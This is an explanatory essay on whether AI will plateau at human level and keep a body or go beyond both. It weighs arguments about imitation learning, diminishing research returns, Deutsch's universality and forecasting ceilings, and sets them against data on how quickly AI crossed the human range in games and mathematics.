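# Would Superintelligent AI Stay at Human Level and Keep a Body, or Outgrow Both?

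## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what otherwise takes a human mind. People who think about its long-term future disagree about how capable these machines will become and what kind of physical existence they will have. Answers to these two questions are usually combined in one of two familiar pictures.

In one view, machines become about as intelligent as people and stay at that level. Each machine has a body, usually with arms, legs and a face. It does a job, stops to rest or recharge, and is repaired when its joints wear out. In a variant of this view, the machine lives in a virtual world, where it has a simulated body and still eats dinner and goes to bed.

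The other view is that machines will pass human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, describes machine intelligence rising through the human level, reaching a stage where the AI itself supplies most of the input to its further growth, and later overtaking the whole of human civilisation. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, physics permits geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never need to sleep or eat, and can copy themselves. Such a mind would have no body to maintain and no need for a home, and on this view it would soon run on the leanest hardware available.

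### Where the human-level robot comes from

The first picture is about a century old, and so is the word "robot". *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play written in 1920 by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1923), depicts a factory of artificial workers. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the name, from *robota*, the hard labour of serfs (Ćirković, 2021, *Robot at 100*). These robots were made of a kind of flesh. Čapek later insisted in a letter that he had imagined "biological machines", and later usage would class them as androids, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Robots*.

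In the first act, the factory's manager describes its robots to a visitor. An engineer, young Rossum, studied human anatomy, found it too complicated, and left out everything that did not help with work, including happiness and playing the piano. The manager says the best worker is the cheapest, "the one whose requirements are the smallest". The factory guarantees that its manual labourers have "average intelligence". Its best robots last about twenty years and then "get used up". Young Rossum also tried to build twelve-foot Super-Robots, but their limbs kept snapping off, and the factory went back to the normal size.

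Čapek's robots already have many of the traits we now expect of robots, though with some surprising gaps. They do not tire, and they work until somebody blows the noon whistle. A robot that seizes up is sent to the stamping-mill to be scrapped rather than repaired. The factory's physiologist is adding pain nerves, because robots that feel nothing break their fingers in the machinery.

Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories around 1940, described his robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers" (quoted in Clarke, 1993, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*). Three built-in laws govern them. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that breaks either of the others. The third law gives every robot a standing reason to look after its body.

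Asimov also defended the human shape on practical grounds. A University of Michigan plot summary of his novel *The Caves of Steel* includes the argument that the humanoid form is the best general-purpose one. The essayist Venkatesh Rao credits him with a more specific reason, that a robot of human size and shape fits into places built for people. Other writers of the time disagreed. According to SF Encyclopedia, Anthony Boucher published two stories in 1943 in favour of "usuform" robots, which are shaped for their task.

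The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on workshops held in 2017 and 2018, gives three reasons why AI is so often portrayed as humanoid. People regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture any other intelligence in human form, as they have with gods and angels. Fictional machines usually do human jobs, so they look like metal versions of the people they replace. Film and television also need bodies to show on screen. SF Encyclopedia adds that humanoid robots are convenient because live actors can play them. It also traces most of the stock jokes about malfunctioning robots to J. Storer Clouston's comic novel *Button Brains* (1933). The Royal Society also lists fiction about disembodied AI: E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", in which humanity depends on one vast distributed system, Robert Heinlein's novel about an AI housed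 in a mainframe computer, and Iain M. Banks' Culture novels, in which Minds govern society.

Those explanations cover the body better than the level of intelligence. The most direct testimony about the level comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, he reports that writers who tried to work out honestly what technology would bring ran into "an opaque wall across the future", because their extrapolations led to superhuman machines and then to things they could not know. Many of them, including Vinge, therefore had a "bag of tricks" for ruling out such machines or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

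Some AI researchers expect robots to surpass the humanlike minds of Asimov's characters. The blog Conscious Entities reports that when the journalist George Dvorsky asked Ben Goertzel and Louie Helm about Asimov's three laws, both expected robots to reach that level, perhaps quickly, and then go on to superintelligence.

### Six claims, two bundles

Each picture bundles together answers to several questions that have little to do with one another. Pulled apart, the claims are these:

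1. **A stop at human level.** Progress in AI halts or slows sharply, and lastingly, somewhere near the ability of people. Such a halt is a plateau.
2. **A physical body.** An intelligent machine needs, or will keep, a particular body with sensors and moving parts, through which it perceives and acts. Having such a body is embodiment.
3. **A simulated body.** A digital mind without a physical body will have a computed one, in a computed world that feeds it sensations.
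4. **Sleep.** Artificial minds will need, or will keep, regular periods of sleep, rest or play.
5. **Maintenance.** Keeping a mind running takes continuing work: power, cooling, the repair and replacement of hardware, and the industries behind all of these.
6. **The simplest substrate.** Minds will end up on the leanest physical material that can carry out their computation. That material, whether neurons or chips, is the substrate.

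One view is that AI will stay at human level, have a real or simulated body, sleep, and need maintenance. The opposing view is that AI will surpass human level, have no body of either kind, never sleep, need very little maintenance, and run on the simplest substrate. People can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. For example, an engineer might expect AI to stall at the level of a good human specialist and to need electricians on call and new chips every few years, but also expect it to run in a data centre without a body and work through the night.

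In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when machines could keep themselves going without people, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. But both assume that even a very capable AI in a data centre depends on mines, chip factories and power plants, so an AI without a body of its own would still need physical upkeep.

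Several of the claims also fail to distinguish what an AI needs from what it will keep. A single bodiless intelligence would refute the claim that an AI needs a body. But even if bodies were optional, it could still be true that an AI will keep one, because its owners or the AI itself chose to or because markets favored it. The same distinction applies to sleep and to simulated bodies.

### What a digital mind is, physically

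A present-day AI model is physically a file containing a very long list of numbers, hundreds of billions or more in the largest models. A training process has adjusted these numbers until calculations with them give useful results. To run the model, a company loads the file onto specialised chips in a data centre, a building full of computers with heavy power and cooling equipment. The chips combine the model's numbers with others that represent a user's message, and calculate a reply piece by piece. The company can load the same file onto many sets of chips, so thousands of copies may be running in different buildings at once. Switching off one copy doesn't affect the file or the other copies.

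It is harder to say what counts as a body when a model in a data centre can steer a robot arm over a network without residing in the arm. Clarke described such a layout in 1993, with processing power and memory kept somewhere safe and stable, communicating with sensors and moving parts wherever the work is. He thought the drawbacks of packing everything into one housing would often clearly outweigh the benefits. On the definition of embodiment used here, a mind that uses a different arm every hour has no particular body, although it acts on the world.

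The self-contained alternative has a long engineering history. *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) describes turtle-like robots, built after the Second World War, that found their own way to recharging plugs. Moravec, a roboticist, is also known for speculating about minds without bodies. A school of thought called embodied cognition treats acting, sensing and thinking as one process. New Atlas' *AI and Humanoids* quotes one of its advocates, the robotics researcher Rolf Pfeifer: "There is no algorithmic ether in which brains arise."

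Digital minds could be built from scratch or copied from human brains. An AI built from scratch, like every model now in use, gets its abilities from programming and training. To make a brain emulation, engineers would scan the structure of a particular person's brain and run it on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls such minds "ems", and nobody has yet made a human one. The difference between the two matters for several of the six claims, because only an emulation would start out with the memories and habits of somebody who had always had a body and slept every night.

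The word "digital" doesn't settle what a superintelligence would run on, either. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) deliberately left open whether it would run on one computer, a network of computers, or lab-grown brain tissue. Čapek's robots, with their vats of liver and brains, were artificial minds that ran on biological material.

### How high is human level?

Human-level AI here means AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence goes well beyond that. Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from making scientific discoveries to dealing with others and judging wisely.

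Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways an intellect can surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, describes them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The If Anyone Builds It website illustrates how much faster physics allows. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of a single neural spike, a machine could run through human-style thoughts some 10,000 times faster than a person. The thousand operations are an assumption, not an estimate of what simulating a real neuron would take.

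A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding more of them or organising them better improves it. It does best on jobs that split into parts. *Superintelligence 5* contrasts it with greater speed, using the example of finding a fact on the internet. In that example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

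A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, however many of them try or however long they take. Its advantage over humans is usually compared to the advantage humans have over other animals. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three could ultimately achieve the same things, though they differ in what they can do directly.

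The three forms complicate the idea of a stop at human level. Even if AI never became better in quality than a capable person, developers could run it a thousand times faster, or run a million copies together, and the result might count as superintelligent under Bostrom's later scheme. His 1998 definition, by contrast, excluded companies and the scientific community, on the grounds that they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation. Anyone who predicts a plateau therefore has to say whether the quality of each mind, its speed, or the combined output of all the minds would level off.

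The dispute also depends on which humans set the standard. Čapek's factory promised average intelligence, while Bostrom measured against the best brains in each field. The gap between an average person and the best living mathematician is large, and an AI could spend a long time in it while observers disagreed about whether it was human-level.

Uneven abilities make "human level" even harder to define. Cotra points out that specialised programs could do arithmetic and play chess early on, while coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions came much later and at around the same time, through broad training. Robots' abilities are also uneven. Lee observes that dancing, which is hard for many people, is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it is difficult. It is unclear whether that even counts as a mental task. Cotra suspects that today's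 humanoid robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, while Lee puts more weight on the hardware, especially the hand.

A system with such a profile reaches human level at different times in different fields, so it can be ahead of people in one, level with them in another and far behind in a third. If "human-level" means matching people on nearly all mental tasks, the system qualifies only when it catches up in its weak fields, and by then it may be far ahead of any human in its strong ones. Someone who judges by the strong fields will declare human-level AI years before someone who judges by the weak ones, even if they agree on every test result.

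## Is there any reason for AI to stop at human level?

AI would plateau at human level only if something caused it to. People have looked for a cause in how AI systems learn, the limits of their builders, the problems the systems work on, and a theory about what minds are.

### Can a system that imitates people surpass them?

The large language models behind today's chatbots begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. There seems to be no reason why a system trained only to predict what a person would do next would do anything better than a person. If it imitates the people in its data accurately, it will make the same mistakes they do, about as often.

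Pooling judgments is the simplest way past this limit. Suppose three judges each decide 70% of their cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. With eleven such judges, the figure is about 92%.

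All of this gain depends on the judges making independent errors. If the three always get the same cases wrong, their majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI and forecasting, notes that researchers have long known that correlated errors reduce the benefit of pooling judgments. It adds a new worry that many forecasters may now privately consult the same AI.

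A model that imitates many people can combine their judgements without an explicit vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games from Lichess. The records contained only the written moves and results, not the board positions or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. After training, each model assigns a probability to every possible next move, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1 it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, while near zero it almost always picks the most probable one.

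Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model at temperature 1 averages its teachers and can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Weak players make different blunders, so the sound move gets more votes than any one blunder. In the experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably the ones where a blunder decides the game.

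The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. They also say that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

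Self-play can produce such solutions because the system learns without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random moves, played millions of games against itself, and adjusted its network toward the moves that won. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the games remained useful for training as it improved.

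Few activities have rules as clear as Go's, but many have answers that a program can check. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This doesn't require a human to have solved the problem, as long as a program can check the answer.

Recent AI results no longer look like imitation of humans. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which no human had disproved. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers improve such systems by giving them a snapshot of old data,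 asking about events whose outcomes are already known, and trying again with different instructions. A human forecaster can't retry a question this way after learning the answer.

So the imitation argument applies only to imitation, and even there pooling weakens it. The argument is stronger where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but no such program exists for judging a constitution or a marriage proposal, so a model may rely on human judgment for much longer in these areas.

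### Copying is easier than discovering

Many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, which took some of the best minds of the seventeenth century to invent. Human text records what people have worked out about the world, often with great effort, and a model trained on it learns the results with little of that effort. Once it has absorbed them, it has to learn from the world through experiments and failed attempts. On this argument, AI would quickly reach the edge of human knowledge and then slow down sharply, for the same reason that people do.

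Some slowing of this kind is likely, at least in fields where new evidence takes time to gather. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who designs it. But AI progress would slow at the limit of what humanity as a whole knows, and no individual is near that limit in more than a few subjects. A system that only copied human knowledge, but copied all of it, would already know more subjects than any person ever has.

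Discovery also gets easier when discoverers share what they find. If one copy of a model works out a new technique, its developers can train later models on the result so that every later copy has it, while each human student has to learn it afresh. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), on the blog Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company describes doubting that language models could produce insights close to the frontier of knowledge, then dropping that objection after the models began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

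### Do builders slow down near their own level?

Nothing in physics singles out human level as a place for AI to stop, but the level may matter because humans are the ones building AI. If Martians, much cleverer or much duller than people, set out to build thinking machines, they might make fast progress until their machines were about as clever as Martians and then find the work getting harder. They would have run out of Martian examples to train on, and they would struggle to write tests harder than they could pass or to tell a brilliant answer from a plausible wrong one. AI built by humans might plateau at human level for the same reasons.

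This argument is better than its obscurity suggests because it supplies a mechanism, but the mechanism has gaps. Recognising good work is often far easier than producing it. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves, but they could count wins. The builders are also an organised profession with libraries, instruments and computers, and together they can achieve far more than any one of them could alone. It isn't obvious whether the machines should stall at the level of the individual or of the whole profession.

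A machine as capable as its builders can help them improve it, and whether this speeds up the work depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. The Martian argument gives a reason to expect progress to slow near human level, but it doesn't show that progress would stop there.

### Tasks with little room above people

A careful ten-year-old can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so nobody will ever be much better at it. The research project AI Impacts (2022) gives other examples of things people do about as well as anyone could, such as choosing lunch from a menu and writing down a phone number. If most valuable work were like this, AI could keep improving without it mattering much.

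Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this kind of case about serious tasks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people owe their power to tools more than to raw intelligence, and that the idea of superintelligence stops making sense once capability is distinguished from power. They also make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in forecasting is irreducible and skilled people are already close to the limit.

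Chaos gives this argument a physical basis, because it limits prediction even for a more intelligent forecaster. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow roughly exponentially, so each tenfold improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount of time. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* cites the originator of the "butterfly effect", who concluded from the behaviour of weather that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent."

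Some forecasting leaves little room for improvement. In 2010, Daniel Reeves and several co-authors compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with very simple statistical models of American football, baseball and box-office takings. The markets did only a few per cent better. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in Reeves's newsletter AGI Friday, Reeves compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather and expects AI to become no more than slightly superhuman at them, at least in the next couple of years.

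Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep the teams even and the results uncertain. The small margins also understate forecasters' skill. In the football data, the market's advantage over the simple model was half as large as the benefit of knowing both teams' records. World politics gives forecasters more room to improve on a guess of 50%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The best sports forecasts beat a policy of always answering 50% by about 0.04 points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site where most questions concern geopolitics, beat that policy by 0.13.

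People also differ widely in forecasting ability, which suggests that most of them are not close to the limit. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

AI has now reached the top of this human range. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several systems level with superforecasters, although it used human forecasts from 2024. Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, the company that certifies Superforecasters, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the two sides answered different questions. He wants a contest on the same questions under the same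 rules. People and machines did answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, but the human entrants were not a team of Hatch's Superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect parity just before a plateau, but parity would also occur if AI were on its way past the human level, so we can't yet tell from these results which is happening. *Tetlock Among the Machines* gives one reason to expect more progress. AI forecasters still have mundane faults, and some can't read web pages that any person can open.

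The evidence on persuasion seems less favourable to the prediction. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 controlled study in which GPT-4 tailored its arguments to its opponent and was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But winning a debate is much easier than talking people into acting against their interests, and Reeves remains unconvinced that AI is already superhuman at persuasion.

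The two predictions rest on a broader claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who work with AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects that in this comparison, every improvement in the AI also counts for the human side. The comparison then tests only whether the person still adds anything, and the essay points out that in chess the human partner stopped adding anything around 2013.

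A long plateau in human progress also doesn't prove that a field has reached its limit. According to the same essay, methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had been stuck at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. After years without improvement, people could have reasonably mistaken 40% for the natural limit.

### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, gives the most radical reason to doubt that AI could outclass people. He believes that thinking machines are possible. In an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School, he derives this from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain, to any level of detail.

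In Deutsch's view, the same principle limits how far machines can surpass us. In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that brains are general-purpose computers, so they can run any program that any other computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. People can remove those limits by adding hardware, since any technology that makes a machine think faster could make a person think faster too. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that there are ideas only some special kind of mind could grasp. Deutsch replies that special mental hardware could only be another computer, and that an artificial device sending the same signals to the rest of the brain would work equally well. He concludes that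 people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood.

The usual objection is that "in principle" ignores practical limits. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) points out that every general-purpose computer is universal in Deutsch's sense, yet nobody concludes that they are equally capable. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* argues that true universality requires infinite memory, which no brain has, and that limiting how much a mind can hold in effect limits which theories it can entertain.

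A person with a pencil could, in principle, carry out the same computation as a data centre running a language model, but far too slowly for any practical use. If the model needs 100 billion multiplications to produce each word, and the person does one a second without a break, the first word will take about 3,000 years.

Deutsch allows that minds can differ in speed and memory. But a difference in speed alone would be enough for Bostrom's speed superintelligence, described earlier. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person gets through a year of thought in under an hour. Deutsch answers that people could speed themselves up to match, though Patel doubts this would be easy. People who did so would also have passed the present human level. Deutsch's argument is about which ideas a mind can understand, and it sets no limit on how fast an AI could work.

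### Diminishing returns to research

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish get caught first, so each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one.

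Thorstad argues that new ideas have become harder to find in computing too. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. But the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold over the same period, and the industry kept the trend going only by putting vastly more money and labour into research. Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would face the same problem, because the easier ideas have already been found.

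Bottlenecks can also slow progress. If one step takes a tenth of the total time and engineers can't speed it up, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Building chip factories and power plants may be such a step.

Thorstad's last point is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. A survey he cites found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

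The linear progress in chess and Go is less discouraging than it sounds. Both games use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means a player's expected score is ten times the opponent's, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. If a program gains Elo points at a steady rate, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed human opponent's therefore grows exponentially. Whether progress looks slow or explosive depends partly on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence in general.

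Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The hypothesis requires very rapid growth over a long period, which others also doubt will occur. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* observes that every runaway process in Earth's history has so far met some limit, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth toward infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

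None of this puts a barrier at human level. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and concedes that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Smoothly diminishing returns would slow progress gradually, and the argument gives no reason for the slowdown to begin at human ability. The chip industry kept up forty years of steady doubling even as its productivity fell eighteen-fold, because effort grew as fast as the difficulty. For AI, the question is how quickly effort will grow once machines supply some of it.

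### Why the brain is an unlikely place for a limit

The opposing case starts from the fact that evolution did not select for intelligence alone. The human brain also had to fit through a birth canal, run on the calories a forager could find, and grow from a single cell. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and AI Impacts lists head size and energy among the constraints that shaped human brains but would not apply to artificial ones.

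The parts differ even more than the packaging. AI Impacts quotes a summary by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith of figures from Bostrom's book:

| | Brain | Computer hardware | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest rate of operation | hundreds of firings a second | 2 billion cycles a second | 10 million |
| Speed of signals | hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second (light) | 1 million |

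Signal speed limits how large a mind can be before its parts get out of sync. At 300 metres a second, a nerve signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in half a millisecond. Light travels 150 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a large metropolitan area could have no more internal signal delay than a human brain.

These ratios compare components and can't be read as ratios of intelligence. A neuron does more in one firing than a transistor does in one switch, and billions of neurons work at the same time. Nobody knows how many chip operations would match a human thought. But the gap is so wide that a machine could waste most of its advantage and still outperform a brain. Machine intelligence would be limited to human level only if the machines' inefficiencies cancelled these advantages almost exactly, and there is no known reason why they should.

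Copying gives digital minds another advantage. Training a surgeon takes decades, and the skill is lost when the surgeon dies. If developers produced one system equal to the best living chemist, they could load its file onto more chips and soon have thousands of exact copies. Engineers can also edit a model and keep only the versions that improve, which they can't do with a person.

The variation among people also suggests that human ability is not just below a limit on thinking itself. Human brains share one basic design and differ little in size, yet people differ enormously in what they can do. If they were near such a limit, the best people in a field should all perform about equally well, as good tic-tac-toe players do. But in most difficult fields, a few people are well ahead of their nearest rivals.

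Patel and Deutsch disagreed about how much of this variation comes from the brain. Patel cited three figures as signs that some brains are better hardware than others: more than a fifth of American adults cannot total a bank deposit slip, the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, and skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch attributed nearly all of the difference to culture, interests and acquired knowledge, and suggested that adoptive parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that separated twins share. Patel's explanation is simpler, but the case against a human-level limit doesn't depend on it. If the differences come from hardware, better hardware gives better minds, and if they come from learning, a machine that can learn more and pass all of it on to its copies has at least as much room to improve.

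AI Impacts concludes from premises like these that superhuman AI is very likely to be possible and, given its economic value, very likely to be built. The later steps of the argument are the weakest. Something can be possible even if nobody is able to make it, and AI Impacts gives the example of recreating the exact arrangement of the water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago. It also acknowledges that social or legal consequences could outweigh the profits. People could therefore decide to stop at human level even though nothing forces them to.

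### At human level, nearby, or everywhere

Even if human level isn't a limit, there could be one just above it. The brain's handicaps show that better minds are possible, but not how much better or in which fields. AI Impacts acknowledges that it has seen no careful accounting of the room for improvement.

Chess gives a rough measure of how far machines can surpass humans. Alexander reports that the best programs can now give a top human player an advantage of about 2.4 pawns and still hold their own, whereas one pawn was enough to restore the human's lead in the early years of machine supremacy. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. The ceiling in chess is therefore well above the best human, though perhaps not unimaginably far, since a guess he got from an AI model put the value of perfect play at three to five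 pawns.

Alexander tries the same exercise for forecasting, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, its score will top out at 56. If it beats Samotsvety, a celebrated forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety beat the best forecasters of 2010, the figure is 65. If people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess, it is 85. Alexander himself says these are back-of-the-envelope figures. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, forecasters scoring 56, 65 and 85 would on average put the chance at 54%, 56% and 62%.

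A ceiling in forecasting would be little evidence of a ceiling in other fields. Reeves largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but disagrees with them about nearly everything else. They think people are close to the limit at most things, with chess as an exception. Reeves expects AI to eventually be wildly superhuman at most things, but not at forecasting. He compares judging AI by its forecasts to judging it by Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

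The evidence so far favours Reeves on this point. It turned out to be possible to do better than the best people at Go, protein structure prediction and mathematics, all of which are hard because of the thinking they require. Better thinking helps much less when a task is hard because of missing information or chance, as in forecasting next month's weather. Many jobs involve both kinds of difficulty. An AI planning a harvest or a military campaign might reason far better than any human expert and still have its plan disrupted by unexpected rain.

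Even where a machine can't improve on the quality of people's work, it could still do the work much faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts gives the example of taking down a phone number, which people already do perfectly. An AI forecaster that was no more accurate than the best human team, but answered in minutes for a few cents, could work on millions of questions that nobody would pay the team to consider.

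## How quickly does AI pass through the human range?

Even if nothing stops AI at human level, it could stay there for a long time. If machines took fifty years to get from a beginner's ability to an expert's, people would spend whole careers beside roughly human-level machines, and the first picture of the future would be accurate throughout. Many people might not notice the human-level stage if it lasted only one year.

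### From beginner to champion

For several tasks, AI Impacts has chosen one level of performance to represent a human beginner and another to represent the best people, then looked up when machines reached each. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) uses the game's existing ranks, which run from 30 kyu for a beginner to about 9 professional dan for the best players. Programs had reached beginner level by 1987 at the latest and passed the top of the scale in 2017.

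AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates AI's crossing of the human range in draughts (checkers) from about 1956 to 1994. The table adds AI Impacts' estimates for chess and the video game StarCraft, and an estimate for backgammon from Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015).

| Task | Range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | around 50 years |
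| Draughts | beginner to superhuman | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| Backgammon | beginner to superhuman | about 20 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Recognising images | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The dates are approximate. Grace's own figure for chess, for example, was about four decades.

The last row looks like an exception because its range is much narrower than the others. In the ImageNet test, a program sees a picture and gets five guesses at what it shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers needed more than 14 years to match a person who had not trained for the test, and then only three more to match one who had. But even the untrained person had been recognising objects since infancy, while a chess beginner has had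 almost no practice at chess. If the range had started with a newborn's ability to recognise objects, the crossing would have taken much longer.

All of these programs kept improving after they reached the level of a human champion. Draughts programs got better for another 13 years, until they played perfectly in 2007.

Chess programs took so long to cross the human range partly because extra computing power adds little skill. Grace reports that a program gains only 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles. The human range is roughly 2,000 points wide, so crossing it through hardware alone would take 33 to 67 doublings, or 67 to 133 years at one doubling every two years. Programs crossed it in 40 or 50 years, so better algorithms and bigger machines must account for much of the progress.

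Grace thought a more brainlike AI might cross the human range faster, and offered a very rough calculation. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so a brain twice the usual size would be about seven standard deviations above average. Brain size and intelligence correlate at about one third, so a person with one would be about two standard deviations more intelligent than average, or perhaps 300 Elo points. At that rate, seven doublings would cross the whole range. But nobody has ever had a brain that large, and a weak correlation among ordinary people is poor evidence of what one could do.

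Apart from that possibility, Grace expected general AI to cross the range slowly as well. A system that combined many narrow skills, each improving gradually, would improve gradually overall, and there was no clear reason for a more general method to progress faster. This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2015, but the record since then, especially in mathematics, goes against it.

### Mathematics in 2026

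In 2021, language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong. By the end of 2025, according to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged the models to be at about the level of a contest problem. That judgement was out of date by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In September, another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

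The Riemann hypothesis gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It says where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the hypothesis. The attempt did produce a better lower bound on the fraction of zeros that are where Riemann said they would be. On 20 November, a little over three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude.

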